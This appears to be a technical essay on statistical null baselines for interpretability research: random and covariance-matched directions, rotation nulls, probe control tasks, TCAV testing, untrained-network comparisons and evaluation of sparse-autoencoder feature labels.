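The isotropic null is the right comparison when the question concerns the network's width. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studied a direction for word frequency and found that larger models had smaller projections on it. Random projections also shrink as a network gets wider, so some decline was inevitable. With 200 random directions per model, the random projections fell with width with a fitted exponent of −0.79, compared with −2.01 for the real ones. Doubling the width would reduce a random projection to 58% of its size and the real one to 25%, so width alone does not explain the trend.

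For most other questions, a cosine also needs an upper reference. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models and compared each direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, many times what random directions would give. But in seven of the models, two estimates of the same direction, made from separate halves of the text pairs, had an average cosine of 0.970. By that standard, the directions turned a long way between the two layers. The true upper reference is probably somewhat lower than 0.970, because that figure comes from layers where the concept is clearest.

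Some cosines are high because of how they are calculated. The same paper reports an average cosine of 0.906 between a concept's settled direction and its direction one layer later. In 45% of cases there was no later layer, so the calculation compared the direction with itself. The average cosine in the remaining cases was 0.828.

### When activations fill few dimensions

The isotropic null is too easy to beat when a few axes account for most of the variance in the activations. Directions computed from those activations lie mostly along the same axes, so they resemble one another whatever they encode.

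The participation ratio (PR), (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², falls below the number of dimensions when the variances λᵢ are unequal. Suppose one axis has a variance of 9 and nine others each have a variance of 1. The variances add up to 18 and their squares to 90, so the PR is 18²/90 = 3.6, although the space has ten dimensions.

The PR also determines the typical cosine under the covariance-matched null. If x and y are independent random vectors with the activations' covariance, the average of (x·y)² is Σλᵢ² and the average squared length of each vector is Σλᵢ. The average squared cosine is therefore roughly Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², or 1/PR, and the typical cosine is about 1/√PR instead of 1/√d. This approximation is good when many axes contribute, but it overstates the cosine when one axis moderately dominates. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) also replaces the full dimension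 with an effective one, in a different field.

If 16 of 4,096 axes share half the variance equally and the other 4,080 share the rest, the participation ratio (PR) is about 64 and the typical cosine is about 0.12, eight times the isotropic value. A cosine of 0.2 would then be nearly 13 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null but fewer than two under the covariance-matched null.

One reason to prefer null directions with the activations' covariance is that they approximate the difference of means between two groups that do not differ systematically. If a large set of texts is split into two groups at random, the difference between their average activation vectors is close to a normal draw with that covariance, apart from its length, by the central limit theorem. The match is looser for probes and for contrast pairs, whose differences have their own covariance.

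Estimating the covariance takes many texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimate has no variance along some axes, and the null draws fill less of the space than real activations do. Quigley therefore compares the PR of the null draws with that of the data, and counts the null as a failure if they differ by more than three standard deviations. For one set of word embeddings the gap was 13 standard deviations, though this mismatch made the main tests stricter.

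Quigley's tests also show that this null can account for some geometric findings but not others. The local dimension of two well-known sets of word embeddings, estimated from distances between neighbouring words, was 26 to 27, compared with 61 to 71 for covariance-matched random points, so the embeddings have structure beyond their variances and correlations. A measure that other researchers had used as evidence of tree-like structure was within two standard deviations of the null average, so the covariance could account for it.

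*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether OLMo-3 had anything like a refusal direction before it was trained as a chat assistant. A direction built from harmful and harmless requests in the base model had a cosine of 0.155 with the assistant's refusal direction. The average absolute cosine for isotropic random directions was 0.012, and the 95th percentile of the covariance-matched null was 0.070. The observed cosine is about ten isotropic standard deviations from zero but only about twice the covariance-matched threshold. Estimates from split halves of the prompts had a reliability of 0.99, so noise did not lower the cosine much. The base model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction, since only 2.4% (0.155²) of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

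The upper reference on that scale is 0.999, the agreement that the model's moral directions reached by the end of pretraining. But the refusal comparison also spans later training, during which that agreement fell to 0.757. This makes 0.757 the fairer reference, and 0.155 is still far below it.

### Saturated nulls

A covariance-matched null can also become impossible to beat. Reblitz-Richardson found this in two widely studied models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where a single coordinate accounted for 59% and 32% of the activation variance, respectively. The largest coordinate in OLMo-3 accounted for only 1.4%. Nearly all the null directions for Qwen pointed one way or the other along the same axis, so the 95th percentile of their absolute cosines was 0.995. For Llama it was 0.90.

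Two directions that Reblitz-Richardson built from different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90 in Qwen. Compared with isotropic directions, this would be very strong evidence that the datasets had identified the same thing. But a cosine that high is unremarkable under the matched null, so comparing it with that null cannot show whether the directions share a concept or only an axis.

The PR of the Qwen activations was 1.0. One coordinate held 59% of the variance, but that alone cannot explain a PR this low. If the remaining 41% were spread over many unrelated coordinates, the PR would be about 1/0.59², or 2.9. A PR of 1.0 means that other large coordinates vary together with the first, so together they form one axis.

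Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this axis in ten models from five families. In the middle layers, the first principal axis accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, extremely large values at a few coordinates and a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the network's attention regardless of the text.

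Massive activations often occur at the first token, so one possible fix is to leave that token out. Doing so reduced the main axis's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Reblitz-Richardson instead standardized the activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and recomputed both the concept directions and the null. The PR rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Standardizing did not change the conclusions in OLMo-3, which did not have the problem, so the procedure did not create results by itself.

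Standardization does not fix every case. One test measured how much of the refusal direction lies in the space spanned by the moral directions. After standardization, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. The choice of method therefore determined whether the refusal direction overlapped with the moral directions more or less than the controls did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that changing the null cannot settle such a case, and that the researcher has to measure at a different token or with a different prompt format. Standardization can also erase real differences in variance along with the artificial ones.

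Luo and colleagues avoided saturation in another way, by drawing random directions from the space spanned by the eight principal axes with the most variance and giving all eight equal weight. The typical cosine between two such directions is 1/√8, about 0.35, no matter how much of the variance lies along the first axis. But the choice of eight axes is arbitrary, and the null doesn't account for how the variance is divided among them.

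### When a known case scores below the null

Saturation makes unrelated vectors look similar. A narrow set of activations can have the same effect without any dominant coordinate, as in the failed positive control at the last token before OLMo-3's answer. That measurement was a projection onto a subspace spanned by several directions, which needs a slightly different null.

A random unit vector's projection onto a k-dimensional space typically has length √(k/d), because each of the k axes contributes an average of 1/d to its squared length. For three moral directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.027. When variance is concentrated in a few directions, the participation ratio (PR) replaces d. The PR at that token is 14.7, so a random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is about the same as the known moral directions.

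The control may have been at a small disadvantage, because Reblitz-Richardson projected each known moral direction onto the other two, whereas the null assumes three. Rescaling the null to two directions lowers its 95th percentile from 0.557 to about 0.45, within the control's range of 0.40 to 0.47. Even with this correction, the measurement would barely separate known moral directions from random ones, so a low score for the refusal direction at this token is uninformative.

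Standardizing does not help here. The largest coordinate at this token held only 0.2% of the variance, and the null's 95th percentile was still 0.52 after standardization. All four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined had a low PR at this point (8.6 to 14.7).

Measuring at another token can help. In a reasoning version of OLMo-3, known moral directions scored 0.22 within the model's written reasoning, below a null of 0.40. At the user's instruction they scored 0.40, above a null of 0.15. A low PR is a warning, but known directions can still beat the null when PR is low. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the known moral directions scored 0.53 at a token with low PR, against a null of 0.48.

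At the same token, OLMo-3's directions for refusing a request and for judging an action had a cosine of 0.10, against a null 95th percentile of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. But if the null cosines are normally distributed with that percentile, about 37% of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular. The low cosine is evidence against a strong resemblance, but it gives no reason to think that training pushed the two directions apart.

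A claim that two sets of directions are unusually separate has to be tested against the low end of the null distribution of overlap. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* reports that a monkey's motor cortex uses nearly perpendicular sets of directions to prepare a movement and to make it. To see how much overlap to expect by chance, the researchers drew 10,000 random subspaces using the covariance of the recorded neurons' activity.

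The evidence on saturated nulls and failed controls comes from one research program that studied four open models, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each problem in only one or two of them. Saturation is mathematically inevitable when a single axis holds nearly all the variance, and Delisle and Tan found such axes independently. It is much less clear how often positive controls fail in other models and for other concepts.

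### Rotating the axes

Claims about single neurons depend on the choice of coordinate axes, unlike angles between directions. To evaluate a claim that neuron 1,204 encodes sentiment, we need to know whether the network's own axes represent sentiment any better than arbitrary axes do.

The rotation null multiplies every activation vector h by the same random rotation matrix Q, so each coordinate of h′ = Qh is a random mixture of the old ones. A single rotated axis is an isotropic random direction, but rotating the whole space has the advantage of keeping the search the same size. A researcher who picks the best of 4,096 neurons in the real data also picks the best of 4,096 perpendicular axes in every null draw.

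Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In theory, the axes of this stream should be arbitrary, because one could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the network would compute nearly the same thing. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that the axes are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately.

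de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation null to 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model with the single best-correlated unit of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation of the matched units on new sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

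The original axes had a similar advantage for human ratings of how pleasant, exciting and controllable words' referents are. The best single unit's correlation with these ratings was 0.032 higher than that of the best rotated axis, and the original axes did better in 9 of the 12 models. However, the rotation that best aligned the axes with the ratings did far better than the original axes. Single neurons therefore carry slightly more information about these concepts than random directions do, but much less than well-chosen directions.

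The advantage arises mostly during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that the residual-stream axes of separately trained networks differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. Part of its evidence is that the distance between the fitted rotation matrix and the identity matrix is almost exactly √(2d), as expected for a random rotation. But a matrix that only reorders the neurons is also about √(2d) from the identity, so this distance cannot show whether the second network has the same kinds of neurons at different positions. De Varda and colleagues allowed for that possibility by letting any unit match any other.

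*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that rotation does not affect the accuracy of a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, so the rotation null cannot test such a probe. If a rotation M turns each input x into Mx, the rotated weights Mw give the same prediction, because (Mw)·(Mx) = w·x, and have the same penalty, because rotation does not change the length of w. The best probe on rotated data is therefore the original probe, rotated. Rotation also does not change cosines, the PR or linear CKA, a common measure of similarity between networks.

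A probe that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights favours solutions that use few coordinates, so its result depends on the axes, unlike that of a probe with a squared penalty. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 coordinates, only one of them relevant, the absolute-penalty probe remained accurate while the error of the squared-penalty probe approached 50%. If a concept occupies one neuron, the absolute-penalty probe should lose accuracy after a rotation. Standardizing each coordinate before fitting makes the result depend on the axes even with the squared penalty.

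Researchers can also test how a probe distributes its weights. De Varda and colleagues found that in all 12 models, a few units carried more of the total weight with the original axes than after random rotations. This result supports the claim that the concept is concentrated in a few neurons. Probe accuracy alone cannot support that claim.

### Choosing a null for a geometric claim

| Claim | Suitable comparison | Further check |
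|---|---|---|
| A projection shrinks faster than the growing width of the network explains | Isotropic directions at each width | Use the same calculation for real and random directions |
| Two directions resemble each other | Covariance-matched directions | Make sure that the null's 95th percentile is not close to 1 |
| A direction matches one of many latents | The largest cosine from an equally large set of covariance-matched directions | Count every latent in the search |
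| A direction is the same in two layers or two training stages | Two estimates of it from separate halves of the data | Exclude comparisons of a direction with itself |
| A direction lies outside a concept's subspace | Covariance-matched directions projected onto that subspace | Known members of the subspace must score above the null |
| Two directions are unusually far apart | The low end of the covariance-matched null | Confirm that the null leaves room for a lower value |
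| A concept belongs to single neurons | Random rotations of all the axes | Use a statistic that rotation can change |

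## Probes and concept vectors compared with shuffled labels and random networks

A probe can predict sentiment from a network's activations with high accuracy even if the network's layers learned nothing about sentiment. The probe is a trained model, and with enough weights and examples it can learn a task on its own. The activations also carry information from the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word before the first layer), and the words alone may be enough to predict the label. To attribute the accuracy to the trained layers, a researcher has to show that neither the probe nor the embeddings explain it.

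Shuffling the labels of individual texts tests only whether a probe does better than chance. If half of 1,000 reviews are positive and their labels are shuffled, a probe will be right about 50% of the time on reviews it has not seen, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% with the real labels would be three standard deviations higher, but a probe that had only learned a list of favourable words would easily pass this test.

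### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder comparison called a control task. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the adverb tag, it was labeled an adverb in every training and test sentence.

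A probe can therefore do well on new sentences, but only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They obtained these results, in percent, from ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
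| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at memorizing random ones. Its small advantage is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds grammatical information in a form that a linear probe misses. Cutting the network's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it slightly increased this network's accuracy on random tags.

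A probe with low selectivity could have memorized its answers, but it may not have. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically. A neural network probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers was still 1.8 points more accurate than the simpler bilinear probe. They concluded that ELMo contains some information about syntax that the bilinear probe cannot extract.

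*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task would label "love" as either a noun or a verb but never both, so the best solution is pure memorization and the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier and scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective of the probes compared by the selectivity measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

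*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed scoring probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if its final accuracy is high.

Researchers still use control tasks, and what they should randomize depends on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other relationship between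 the vectors and their labels. All 50 real probes beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Concept activation vectors

A probe's direction can also help measure whether a network's output responds to a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), and applied it to image classifiers. Testing whether a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes takes four steps.

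1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
2. Record the activation vectors of both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped photographs.
3. For each zebra photograph x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v. Here f(x) is the activation vector, and h gives the network's score for "zebra" as a function of it. S(x) is the rate at which that score rises as the activations move along v.
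4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x).

Even a set of unrelated photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector against new random photographs, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. They divided the significance threshold by two as a Bonferroni correction and reported only the vectors that passed. The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for the concept of dots in the zebra class at one layer.

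Dividing the significance threshold by two, to 0.025, does not correct for all the tests. The golf ball results for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, cover three textures at ten layers, for 30 tests in total. If none of the textures mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 53% chance of at least one false positive.

Kim and colleagues ran a positive control. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which had relied on the captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a network's dependence on a concept, but it does not measure how often TCAV reports a dependence that is absent.

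### What repeated runs can show

With R runs, the t statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s/√R),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the average is 0.515 and s is 0.1. With 30 runs, t is 0.8, which is far from significant. With 500 runs, t is 3.4 and the p-value is about 0.001. The concept pushes slightly more than half of the zebra photographs towards "zebra" in both cases, and only the number of runs has changed.

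A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept photographs. Suppose the 50 "concept" photographs were actually chosen at random, and the method is a difference of means. Each vector is then the average of those 50 photographs minus the average of a new random set, so chance features of the 50 photographs affect every vector. If each random set also contains 50 photographs, the vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with one another. With 500 photographs in each random set, the cosine rises to about 0.91.

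These meaningless vectors will tend to produce similar TCAV scores that differ from 0.5. In layers near the network's output, the TCAV score may be close to 0 or 1, because the zebra score is an almost linear function of the activations there and has nearly the same gradient for every photograph. Moving the activations along any fixed direction, meaningful or not, therefore raises the zebra score for almost all photographs or for almost none. With enough runs, the random photographs will pass the t-test as a significant concept.

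*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets. It trains 30 vectors per concept and applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. Comparing against random vectors helps if their scores do not average exactly 0.5, although the paper found that the average is often very close. But the test still compares two averages, and every run uses the same concept photographs, so adding runs can make a meaningless set of photographs statistically significant.

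A valid test would treat the average over all runs as a single result. The researcher would then repeat the whole procedure B times, each time replacing the concept photographs with a new random set of the same size. The p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of random sets whose average is at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's. Extra runs make each average more precise but don't add null draws.

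Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that the t-test performed badly on pairs that seemed unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, or colours and aprons. TCAV gave a significant result at every layer they tested. For the sharks, they then kept the TCAV score and changed only the null. The share of significant tests fell to 80% with isotropic random directions and to 60% with vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. These figures are not corrected for multiple tests. They fit a total of 15 tests (three textures at five layers), so 60% would be nine tests.

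Pfau and colleagues also proposed a score that moves the activations a fixed distance along the vector and measures the change in the network's prediction. With the label-shuffled null, 13% of the shark tests were significant before a Bonferroni correction and none were afterwards. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores texture in sharks, so some of the apparent false positives may be real effects. Even so, a test that always gives a significant result cannot help a researcher choose between concepts or layers.

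Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this for images, tables, text and combined image-text models. Their proof treats the concept examples as fixed and doesn't require them to share a concept, so a stable vector may not represent anything meaningful.

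In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. A tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for a photograph whose sensitivity is near zero. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the excess variance to this all-or-nothing count. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs of modest size, since the variance of the average falls as 1/R, where R is the number of runs. This works well for estimating a score, but it also produces the small standard errors that make trivial differences statistically significant.

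Changing the concept examples can change the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that vectors for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when they came from different datasets. They also cite *Explaining Explainability* for the findings that a concept's vector varies between layers, overlaps with vectors for related concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Using more random photographs does not fix any of these problems.

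### Untrained networks as a null

Random labels and random concept sets leave the trained network unchanged, so they cannot separate what its layers learned from what the words alone provide. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through untrained layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from the untrained layers' output and 96.6% from ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training the layers.

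Hewitt and Liang argued that the probes reached these similar scores in different ways. The probe on the untrained layers scored 75.7% on random tags, against 65.2% for the trained layer, so words were easier to recognize in the untrained layers. They inferred that the probe on the trained layer must rely more on grammatical information that ELMo had learned. This inference is plausible but indirect, because accuracy on random tags measures how well a probe can identify words, not how much it relies on their identity in the real task.

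The untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, not far below the 26.0 of ELMo's trained first layer, even though their information about grammar came from the embeddings. This is a reason for caution about the view in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, that high selectivity is a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

A network may also carry such information without using it. Méloux and colleagues cite *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021), which showed that probes can recover properties that the network inherited from its embeddings and does not need for its task. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even if the property has no effect on the output.

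Méloux and colleagues used untrained networks as the null when they tested sentiment probes on BERT. The same test works for any statistic that a researcher can recompute on a randomized network. Their December 2025 preprint used 20 untrained copies of BERT. They presented the work at ICML 2026, and a November 2026 revision uses 100 copies.

The result did not change, and no layer of the trained BERT was significantly better than the untrained networks. If the threshold was 0.05, then for each layer at least five of the 100 untrained networks must have done as well or better.

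Increasing the number of untrained networks from 20 to 100 lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.048 to 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers requires 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which would take 239 networks to reach. A method that brain imaging uses for clusters needs fewer networks. The researcher would record only the best layer's result in each untrained network, measured in standard deviations so that layers are comparable, and compare every trained layer with the distribution of those results. This accounts for the search over layers, so even 20 networks could give a corrected p-value of 0.048.

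No layer passed the test for sentiment, even without correction. Low power may be part of the explanation. In each round of cross-validation, the probe had 768 weights and only about 900 training sentences, so it could easily fit noise without a strong penalty. That noise would make a modest difference between trained and untrained networks harder to detect.

Méloux and colleagues also probed BERT for parts of speech, using 500 sentences from the standard CoNLL-2003 dataset. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and significantly exceeded that of the untrained networks only there. The effects measured against untrained networks were also much smaller than those measured against always guessing the most common tag. The researchers caution that the other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already readable from the token embeddings.

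Such comparisons can also depend on how much training data the probe gets. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones at predicting parts of speech, but fell clearly behind when the researchers reduced the probe's training data. With random embeddings, a probe has to learn about each word separately, whereas trained embeddings place similar words close together, so the probe can generalize to words it has rarely seen. That advantage mostly disappears when the probe has enough examples of every word. Reporting the comparison at several sample sizes is therefore more informative than reporting a single accuracy.

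### Which weights to randomize

The third experiment tested the claim that language models learn linear representations of space, which Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They had used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from a model's activations on their names. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of these analyses on Pythia-160m, a small open model. They averaged the activation vectors over the tokens of each place name and trained a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, to predict latitude and longitude.

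This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the transformer blocks, the layers above them. They measured R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the predictions explain. The raw embeddings predicted the coordinates far better than random guessing, so the names carried geographical information before any block had processed them. Random blocks made that information harder to read. The trained blocks did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the final layers.

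Randomizing the whole network would have tested a different hypothesis. A model could outperform a fully random network simply because its trained embeddings place "Paris" near "Lyon", even if its blocks added nothing. Randomizing only the blocks controls for this, but random blocks scramble information that was in the embeddings. A trained layer could therefore outperform the random blocks even if geography were harder to read from that layer than from the raw embeddings.

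| Comparison | What the probe can still use | What a better result for the trained layer means |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The identity of each word, from its random vector | Training helped somewhere, possibly only in the embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | What the embeddings learned, partly scrambled | The trained blocks preserve or add more readable information than random ones |
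| Trained embeddings alone | What the embeddings learned | The blocks made the information easier to read than it was at the start |

To claim that a network builds a representation of space as it processes a name, a researcher would need to show that a probe on the trained network outperforms probes on both the random blocks and the raw embeddings. The experiment on Pythia-160m shows that a large part of the R² from a place-name probe can come from the embeddings, but it cannot settle how much geography larger models learn.

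Outperforming an untrained network is also very weak evidence that a network encodes a particular concept. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a better result shows only that something it learned helps to predict the label. A model that had learned which language a place name comes from could predict coordinates much better than a random network without representing location at all. Ruling this out requires controlling for the rival concept, for instance by testing whether the probe can still locate towns within a single country.

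Méloux and colleagues list some stricter nulls, including partly trained versions of the same network and controls that preserve its performance on the task. Several of their nulls require no retraining and at most one pass through the network per draw, so researchers can apply them to large models too.

BERT's sentiment probes failed to beat even this weak baseline, probably because the words in a film review reveal so much about its sentiment that a trained network has little room to do better. A harder test would use sentences whose individual words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as "not bad at all". A probe on an untrained network should do poorly on these sentences because it has little information beyond the words themselves.

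### Several explanations for the same evidence

Méloux and colleagues trace these failures to a deeper problem, which better baselines alone cannot solve. They treat an explanation as an estimate. The researcher chooses a set of candidate explanations, a distribution μ of queries about the network, and a measure D of the error in a predicted answer. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error,

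L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(network), S_e(q))],

where q(network) is the true answer to the query and S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts. For a linear probe, the candidates are linear classifiers, the queries concern the labels of ordinary inputs, and the error is the classification loss. The task is identifiable if only one candidate has the smallest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant.

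Probing often fails this condition. Suppose a layer stores the sentiment of a text in coordinate h₁ and an exact copy in h₂, and later layers use only h₁. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give identical predictions on every text. All three directions would beat shuffled labels and untrained networks by the same margin, yet changing h₂ would have no effect on the output. Testing more texts would not show which direction the later layers use, and neither would preferring simple explanations, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally simple.

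Interventions can separate these candidates, because changing h₁ and h₂ one at a time shows which of them matters. More generally, Méloux and colleagues prove that when some candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In their small example, two parallel pathways can each produce the behaviour alone, and interventions on single components are enough to tell the explanations apart. They regard finding the right interventions as an open problem in large networks, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

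Méloux and colleagues go too far in calling non-identifiability the common root of false discoveries in interpretability, because it doesn't explain their own BERT experiment well. Whether a linear probe can predict sentiment from BERT's activations is a well-defined question, and the answer is yes. The mistake is to treat that answer as evidence about what BERT learned. They do list such mismatches between measurement and claim as a separate kind of failure, and comparison with an untrained network is a good way to expose them. Non-identifiability is more relevant once a probe has passed that test and a researcher wants to claim that the network uses the probe's particular direction.

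In that situation, they recommend reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. They concede that a researcher can still choose the candidates and queries so that a favoured explanation wins. Their framework requires only that the researcher disclose this choice, so that readers can recognize it as an assumption.

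## Feature descriptions compared with random directions and random dictionaries

A person or language model labels an SAE's latents after training by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate each one. Both are good at finding patterns, so a convincing label is informative only if the same procedure gives worse labels to directions with no special meaning.

### How a latent gets a label and a score

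A researcher runs the network on a large body of text and records how strongly each latent activates on each token. A language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and writes a short description such as "units of measurement". Writing these descriptions by hand is impractical because a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents.

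Researchers test a description by having a language model use it to predict when the latent fires. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token, which takes a lot of computation. In detection, it only judges whether a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, runs detection by mixing texts from different levels of activation with random texts that don't activate the latent, and showing the model five at a time.

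The result is usually an accuracy or an AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A description can be much too broad and still score highly on a test in which half of the examples activate the latent. Most of the description's matches in ordinary text could be false alarms, as with the latent for a rare concept.

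Paulo and Belrose object that these scores depend on how well the model words the description as well as on how consistent the latent is. They propose a test called intruder detection, which needs no description. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model and averaged 64%, or 78% when the activating texts came from the highest tenth of activations. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

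A score of 20% is expected when the four texts have nothing in common. The texts with the highest projections on a random direction can also have something in common, so a latent could score above 20% without being more meaningful than a random direction.

### Patterns in random directions

Researchers had reported that individual neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random directions. *Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested this on AlexNet, trained to recognize places, by comparing each neuron with a fixed list of visual concepts and counting how many different concepts had a matching neuron. Randomly rotating the axes of the network's fifth convolutional layer reduced the count by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less.

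The rotated network can still produce the same outputs if its next layer undoes the rotation, so worse performance does not explain the drop in matching concepts. This is strong evidence that AlexNet's neurons align with concepts better than random directions do. However, the random directions still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the neurons did, and a researcher who looked only at those matches could have presented random directions as concept detectors.

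*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described a related problem in a language model. The researchers gave BERT a large dataset of sentences and examined those that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These seemed to share a consistent pattern, but the pattern could be an illusion.

Even if a neuron's top-activating sentences really are alike, that doesn't show that the neuron has a meaning, because a random direction's top-activating sentences can also be alike.

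Geometry explains part of this. Suppose that the activation vectors have k independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher takes the ten texts in a million with the highest projections on a random direction. Their projections average about t = 4.5. The texts share this component and are otherwise unrelated, so the typical cosine between two of them is

t²/(t² + k − 1).

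The cosine is about 0.03 with k = 768, where the texts have almost nothing in common, and about 0.5 with k = 20. Real activations often have a low effective dimension, so the top texts for any direction can be quite similar.

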